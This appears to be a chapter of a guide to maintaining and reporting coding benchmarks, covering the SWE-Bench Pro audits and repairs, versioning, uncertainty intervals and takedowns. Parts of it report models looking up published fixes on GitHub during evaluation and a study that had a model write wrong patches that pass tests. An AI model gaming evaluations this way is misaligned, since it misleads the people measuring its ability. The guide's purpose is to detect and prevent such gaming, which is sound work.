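Comparing systems helps because harder tasks should lower every system's score. Suppose a new model solves 70% of the public tasks and 45% of the held-out ones. Its gap of 25 points is clearly larger than chance would produce, but it is only 16.5 points larger than the baseline's gap, and that difference is within the margin of error of about 18 points. The builders should check the model's patches for signs of memorisation before accusing anyone of training on the benchmark.

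The held-out split also becomes less useful over time. For a model whose training data end in June 2026, only the 31 tasks merged after that date are new, and a score on 31 tasks has a margin of error of about 18 points. Frequent testing speeds up the decline, because a team that submits 20 versions and keeps the best is tuning on the held-out tasks. The builders therefore limit each team to two submissions a year and report only the total score.

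Running a hosted model also sends the tasks to the company that operates it, so the builders use accounts whose terms prohibit training on inputs. Once most new models are trained on data from after September 2026, the builders will publish the 80 tasks with credit to their authors and collect a new held-out set.

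## Correcting tasks, versioning and reporting scores

Benchmark builders write new held-out tasks to replace ones that models may have seen. They also have to deal with tasks that were faulty from the start, and every correction changes what a score means. SWE-Bench Pro is a well-documented case. Its 731 public tasks went through an outside audit and two repairs in the second half of 2026.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

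OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026, when it stopped using SWE-bench Verified. In July, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-Bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation.

An automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks, based on each task's description, its tests and models' attempts at it. Two reviews of those tasks ran in parallel. In one, agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, inspected the repository, ran tests and studied why models had failed. After the agents had made several independent passes, a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision. In the other, five experienced software engineers judged each task, at first without the filter's notes.

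The agent review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. Most of the faults were of four kinds:

- **Overly strict tests** demand details of implementation that the description does not mention.
- **Underspecified descriptions** leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that a reader could not reasonably infer.
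- **Low-coverage tests** check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass.
- **Misleading descriptions** point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

The two reviews disagreed most about low coverage. It was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. A likely reason is that when a test is too strict, the good solutions it fails are evidence of the problem, whereas a lenient test produces only passes, which nobody has much reason to investigate.

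The audit may have counted too few or too many broken tasks. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter let through, and some of those may be broken. The engineers saw only tasks that the filter had marked as suspicious, with no sound ones mixed in, which may have made them quicker to find fault. OpenAI reports that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a task. That could be because the filter was very accurate or because the engineers expected to find problems.

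### Scale AI's repair

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) describe the October release in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. After two earlier rounds of repairs, they ran two kinds of automatic audit on all 731 tasks. In the first, a language model compared each task's description with its tests and reference patch without running anything, and a person reviewed the findings. In the second, two strong models attempted every task, each in two scaffolds, and another model judged whether the system or the task caused each failure. The first audit flagged 161 tasks and the second added 39, since some faults only show up when a capable system writes a sensible solution and the tests reject it.

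Twenty-three contracted engineers then ruled on the 200 flagged tasks, citing the file and line behind each decision. This took 404 hours, or about two hours per task. They rejected the flags on 45 tasks, and 26 of the rejected flags were for descriptions that supposedly gave away the solution.

The engineers could correct a task's description but never changed a test to match it, because a weaker test would change what the benchmark measures. If the tests were at fault, they normally removed the task. After a correction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch wrote a solution from the corrected description alone. The correction went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

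One repaired task comes from Vuls, a program that scans computers for security flaws. The task was to list installed applications. When the program could not read an application's name, the hidden test expected `Sample`, the folder name without its `.app` ending. The description didn't mention removing the ending, so systems returned `Sample.app`. After the engineers added this detail, all five systems in a later comparison solved the task, which none had solved before.

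The table counts each repaired or removed task once, under its main fault.

| Fault | Effect on scores | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the description never states | Too low | 119 | 22 |
| Description contradicts the tests | Too low | 10 | 5 |
| Fault in the grading setup or the container | Mostly too low | 228 | 19 |
| Description gives away the solution | Too high | 18 | 4 |
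| Tests check too little, or check incidental details | Mostly too high | 1 | 33 |
| Miscellaneous | Unclear | 15 | 6 |
| Total | | 391 | 89 |

The 480 tasks make up 66% of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate, but the two figures measure different things. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only individual change was to grading files, for example to run only the relevant tests instead of all the project's tests. The 21 miscellaneous cases include rewordings that did not fix a fault. Without these two groups, 236 tasks (32%) remain, which is within OpenAI's range.

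On the 642 tasks of V2, Claude Opus 5 solves 638 (99.4%), and the weakest of the 11 systems tested solves 87.2%. Dan and colleagues conclude that small differences between the strongest systems no longer reflect ability. They therefore also report scores on a "Hard" split of 51 tasks, where scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%. They selected tasks that at least two of five model families had failed, which puts those families at a disadvantage against a system that played no part in the selection.

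### Blocking access to the published fixes

The fixes for SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks are on GitHub, where a system with internet access can look them up. Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied the developers' solution from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The 114 lost tasks make up 15.6 points on the 731-task benchmark, more than the 12.2-point gap between the best and worst systems on V2.

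The effect varies between models. When Claude Opus 5 ran the V2 tasks with an open network, it contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 runs. V2 limits a system's network access to the model while it works. The harness then grades the patch in a fresh container. If the result differs from the verdict in the system's own container, the harness grades the patch twice more in fresh containers and uses the majority verdict.

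Another group independently repaired the same benchmark and called the result SWE-Bench Pro Verified. The comparison below relies on Dan and colleagues' description of this rival project.

| | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | SWE-Bench Pro Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks examined | All 731 | Those named in public reports and outside audits |
| Tasks changed | 391 repaired, 89 removed | 102 refined |
| Check on the repairs | An engineer solves the task from the new description | Trial runs by models |
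| Network while the system works | Only the model is reachable | A list of sites is blocked |

The engineer's check is better evidence than a model's trial run, because a model may reproduce the published fix from its training data. V2 also restricts network access more tightly, because a list of blocked sites can miss copies of the code hosted elsewhere.

Both projects report that access matters. In SWE-Bench Pro Verified, blocking the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. Random variation between runs would produce changes in both directions, so it cannot explain such a large imbalance.

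### Faults that survived the repair

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked a model to write patches for V2 tasks that would pass the tests without solving the problem. The model succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. A patch counted only if it failed an additional test that the reference patch passed. On another 35 tasks, a patch passed the original tests, but the checks did not settle whether it was correct. Models judged all the patches, with no human labels.

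In a sample of 100 tasks, 23% had tests that can accept a wrong patch (95% interval about 16% to 32%). This does not mean that scores are inflated by 23 points. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, Rajan's deliberate attempts to pass the tests with wrong patches succeeded on 8% of tasks, but the check confirmed only 12 of 1,344 passing patches from leaderboard systems (0.9%) as wrong.

The result fits the way Dan and colleagues worked. Their rules dealt thoroughly with tests that rejected correct solutions. But the engineers wrote no new tests, so when they noticed a test that was too lenient, they could do little except remove the task.

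Adding tests automatically is also risky, because 65 of the 105 tests (62%) that a model wrote for Rajan failed on the reference patch. Before adding a test, builders should check that the reference patch passes it and the wrong patch fails it. Rajan made both checks for all 23 tasks, so the maintainers could include those tests in a later version.

### Automatic and continuous audits

Few benchmarks get 404 hours of engineers' time. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It found major problems in 25.7% of all tasks and 14.1% of coding tasks.

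The best test of the method used repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had proposed without seeing the audit. The agent had found 14 of the 21 separate problems these repairs addressed, or 17 on a looser definition of a match. Only 58% of its findings matched a problem on the maintainers' list, though some of the others were real faults that the maintainers had missed. The 25.7% is therefore best read as the share of tasks that deserve a closer look. Wang and colleagues also report that average scores on SWE-bench Verified rise by 9.9% without the flagged tasks. This is weak evidence that those tasks are faulty, since removing tasks that are merely hard would also raise scores.

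The builders of Terminal-Bench 2.0 reviewed its tasks and tried to cheat its graders before release, but within months its public trackers contained more than 50 open reports of faulty tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for handling such reports continuously. Agents collect the reports, task files and earlier attempts, propose a diagnosis and a repair, and rerun the reference solution. A maintainer must approve each repair before the benchmark is changed.

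Buchanan and colleagues used the procedure to repair 28 of the 89 tasks and released the result as Terminal-Bench 2.1. Twelve of these had broken since release because a package, website or online service they relied on had changed. Compared with the final list of repairs, the agents had 71.4% recall and 57.1% precision. These figures are consistent with the agents flagging 35 tasks, 20 of which needed repair, and missing eight others that did. The agents are accurate enough to sort reports but not to edit tasks without supervision.

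They then ran 19 agents on both versions. The ranking stayed almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order), but scores changed by up to 12 points and agents moved by up to three places. The two weakest agents scored lower on the repaired version, while most of the others gained. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, and making them solvable does little for agents that rarely solve hard tasks. Adding a fixed number of points to an old score therefore doesn't give the new one.

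### Fourteen faulty tasks in the invented benchmark

Suppose a newer system solves 150 of the 200 public tasks in version 1.0 of the invented benchmark, a score of 75.0%. The builders then audit the public split and find 14 faulty tasks. Of these, 11 have tests that reject correct fixes and three have tests that accept incomplete ones. The system had failed all 11 and passed two of the other three. After the builders remove the 14 tasks, its score is 148 of 186, or 79.6%.

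Advertising the rise from last month's 75.0% to this month's 79.6% as a 4.6-point improvement would be false, because neither the model nor its patches have changed. Comparing two systems across versions is just as misleading. A rival that solved 154 tasks in version 1.0 (77.0%) appears to be behind the model's 79.6%. But if it passed all three lenient tasks and failed the other 11, its corrected score is 151 of 186 (81.2%), and it is still ahead.

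Developers have a reason to report a task that unfairly rejects their system's patch but little reason to report one that accepts a bad patch. Repairs based only on complaints therefore tend to raise scores, so benchmark builders should also check a sample of the tasks that most systems pass.

### Version numbers

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, recommends three-part version numbers such as 1.0.0. The first part changes for significant design changes, the second for additions or adjustments, and the third for bug fixes. This can mislead readers of a benchmark, because removing 14 faulty tasks is a bug fix and could change the version only to 1.0.1, even though the score moves by 4.6 points.

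A better rule depends on what has to happen to old results.

| What changed | What old results need | New version of the invented benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet wording or licence notices | Nothing | 1.0.1 |
| Tasks removed | Recalculation from the results of each task | 1.1.0 |
| Tests, or the program that reads the test log | Regrading of the stored patches | 1.1.0 |
| Descriptions, time limits or network access for the system | A new run of the system | 2.0.0 |

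Readers can then compare two scores directly if the first two parts of their version numbers match. If only the first part matches, someone with the stored patches and results can update the older score without running the system again. If the first part differs, the older system has to run again. Under this rule, V2 is the right name for the repaired SWE-Bench Pro because the repair changed descriptions and network access. Terminal-Bench 2.1 would have been 3.0 because its maintainers changed instructions and resource limits.

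The builders of the invented benchmark release version 1.1.0 with 186 public tasks. They also drop the single flaky test from each of the three tasks listed in the datasheet, then regrade the stored patches and find that no verdict changes. A public change record gives the identifier, fault and evidence for every removed or edited task. Buchanan and colleagues recommend keeping such a record and tying each numbered release to the digests of its tasks.

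If a benchmark has no useful version number, evaluators have to identify the files they used. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, does this because its counts of passing patches depend on the version. For SWE-Bench Pro, it records a dataset revision from August 2026 and a harness commit from May 2026. The dataset and harness change separately, so a report needs to identify both.

### The uncertainty in one score

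A score of 79.6% also depends on which tasks happened to be in the benchmark. Dan and colleagues report 95% Wilson intervals, which work well for small samples and for scores near 100%. For a share *p* of *n* tasks solved, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The simpler formula used above for the gap between the public and held-out scores fails when scores are close to 100%. The best system on the Hard split of V2 solved 50 of 51 tasks, and the simpler formula gives an upper limit of 101.8%. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 89.7% to 99.7%.

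For the invented benchmark, the interval is 68.6% to 80.5% for 150 of 200 and 73.2% to 84.7% for 148 of 186. The change from 75.0% to 79.6% comes entirely from removing known tasks, so the overlap between the intervals does not mean the change could be due to chance. The intervals estimate how the system would do on other tasks of the same kind.

NIST's *New Report*, which presents the US standards agency's February 2026 publication, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed set of tasks, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider population of similar tasks. Suppose the system runs five times on the 186 tasks in version 1.1.0 and solves 148, 145, 150, 147 and 150 of them, an average of 148 (79.6%). The variation between runs gives a 95% interval of 78.2% to 81.0% for benchmark accuracy. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider, at about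 73% to 85%, because more runs cannot make up for having only 186 tasks.

Comparing two systems on the same tasks takes more than checking whether their score intervals overlap. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with an interval of 74% to 89%. It sensibly warns that a second model with 87 correct answers may be no better, because the intervals overlap, but overlapping intervals can also hide a real difference.

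Counting the tasks that only one of the two systems solved is more sensitive. In one of Dan and colleagues' experiments, the model Kimi K3 solved 96.0% of tasks with one scaffold and 97.7% with another, and the intervals overlap. But it solved six tasks only with the first scaffold and 17 only with the second. If the two scaffolds were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. The rival in the invented example solves three more tasks than the system. If the rival alone solved 12 tasks and the system alone solved nine, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about two times in three, so the result would not show that the rival is better.

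### What a score report must state

Each entry in this report on the newer system prevents a mistake that has already come up.

| Item | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version | 1.1.0, public split, 186 tasks | The same patches score 75.0% on version 1.0 |
| Files | Checksum of the list of image digests; harness commit | A rebuilt image or a new harness can change verdicts |
| Model | Exact version, provider and reasoning effort | Providers may serve the same model differently |
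| Scaffold | Name, version and tools | Changed one model's score on V2 by up to 7.5 points |
| Limits | Two hours and 16 gigabytes of memory per task | Affects which solutions finish |
| Network | Only the model reachable during work; none during grading | 351 solved tasks became 237 |
| Runs | Five, with 148, 145, 150, 147 and 150 tasks solved | A single run may be lucky |
| Score | 79.6%; interval 78.2% to 81.0% for these tasks, about 73% to 85% for similar ones | Shows what the score can support |
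| Score on the 169 tasks published in full | 79.3% (134 tasks on average) | Others can still reproduce it if a source project disappears |
| Results for each task | File with a pass or fail for every task and run | Allows recalculation after a correction |
| Interests | The evaluator also sells the scaffold | Readers can allow for bias |

Buchanan and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with one scaffold than with another. Most of the gap disappeared when they extended the time limit to 32 times the standard. The slower scaffold had mainly run out of time, so the original gap reflected speed more than ability.

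Official guidance covers most of the list. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record the model version, provider, code commit and settings, run several trials, report uncertainty and keep full logs. It also recommends disabling internet access where a test does not need it. The guidance formally excludes tests of AI agents, although the Network notes that many of the practices apply to them. ISED adds a statement of possible conflicts of interest, which evaluators often forget. Neither document mentions image digests, which matter a great deal for code benchmarks but little for multiple-choice questions.

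In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers AI agents and includes a part on analysing and reporting results. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft suggests reporting results for individual items as well as totals, describes releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice and asks for qualified claims.

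The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be required, and they run each task five times themselves. They want this partly to measure the margin of error, and partly because a single run cannot show whether an agent that solves 70% of tasks always fails on the same 30%, which its users can learn to avoid, or fails on different tasks each time. Repeated runs cost more, but a builder who cannot afford five full runs can repeat a random sample of tasks and say so.

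NIST (2026) requires only that the public results of its own evaluation programme show the dataset, task, model name, metric, score and uncertainty. That is enough when one organisation runs every model in the same way, but not for scores that companies publish about their own systems.

Current practice falls far short of any of these lists. Ghosh and colleagues collected 101,843 published results and found that 96.5% of model, benchmark and metric combinations lacked at least one basic setting needed for reproduction, such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Where developers and outside groups had reported the same kind of result, the outside groups had reported 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. For 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so there was no second measurement to compare it with.

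The results come from Every Eval Ever, a shared format and public collection for evaluation results, which has a field for the evaluator's relationship to the model's developer. Ghosh and colleagues trace each score through five levels: family of benchmarks, composite index, benchmark, split and metric. There is no level for the version, so a catalogue has to list SWE-Bench Pro and V2 as separate benchmarks to avoid mixing scores that aren't comparable.

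### Retiring a benchmark

Some benchmarks are no longer worth repairing. OpenAI helped make SWE-bench Verified, and its later announcement about the benchmark worked as a retirement notice because it gave reasons and named a replacement, though OpenAI stopped recommending that replacement after five months. A good notice also gives the final version number and explains which comparisons remain valid. It belongs in the datasheet and at the top of the download page, where people who don't read announcements will see it.

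Ghosh and colleagues provide a status field that marks a benchmark as maintained, deprecated or superseded. Builders have to fill it in by hand, because the software that creates the rest of the record does not collect this information. An empty field therefore does not mean that a benchmark is still in use.

Builders should keep the files of a retired benchmark online so that others can check old scores. A benchmark that the best systems have almost solved is also useful for testing product updates, because, as Dan and colleagues point out, a failure on a task that all recent systems solve is a useful warning. People can also use such a benchmark to compare how many tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) systems use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another, at nearly the same score.

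### Takedowns

A copyright complaint can force builders to withdraw tasks without warning. Under section 512 of the DMCA, a US hosting site that receives a valid complaint must remove the material promptly to stay protected from liability. If the complaint is mistaken, the uploader can send a counter-notice. The site then restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the complainant goes to court.

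A takedown differs from an ordinary correction because the affected material must also be removed from old versions. Suppose a company shows that one project in the invented benchmark contains a file copied from its commercial product. The project supplies 12 of the 186 public tasks. The builders release version 1.2.0 with 174 tasks and delete the affected records, images and mirror from versions 1.0 and 1.1. The system had solved nine of the 12 removed tasks in its first run, so its score for that run is now 139 of 174, or 79.9%.

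People outside the builders' group can no longer rerun the full earlier versions. The file of per-task results can stay online because it contains only identifiers and verdicts, none of the company's code. Anyone can still use it to calculate each earlier system's score on the remaining 174 tasks. Builders who published only totals would have to rerun all those systems, and some of the models might no longer be available.

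The builders also need to contact people who have already downloaded the images, because deleting a file from one site does not delete other people's copies. They should list the identifiers of the 12 tasks in the change record with the date and the words "withdrawn after a copyright complaint". If the complaint proves mistaken, they can restore the tasks under the same identifiers in version 1.3.0, and the old results for those tasks will count again.
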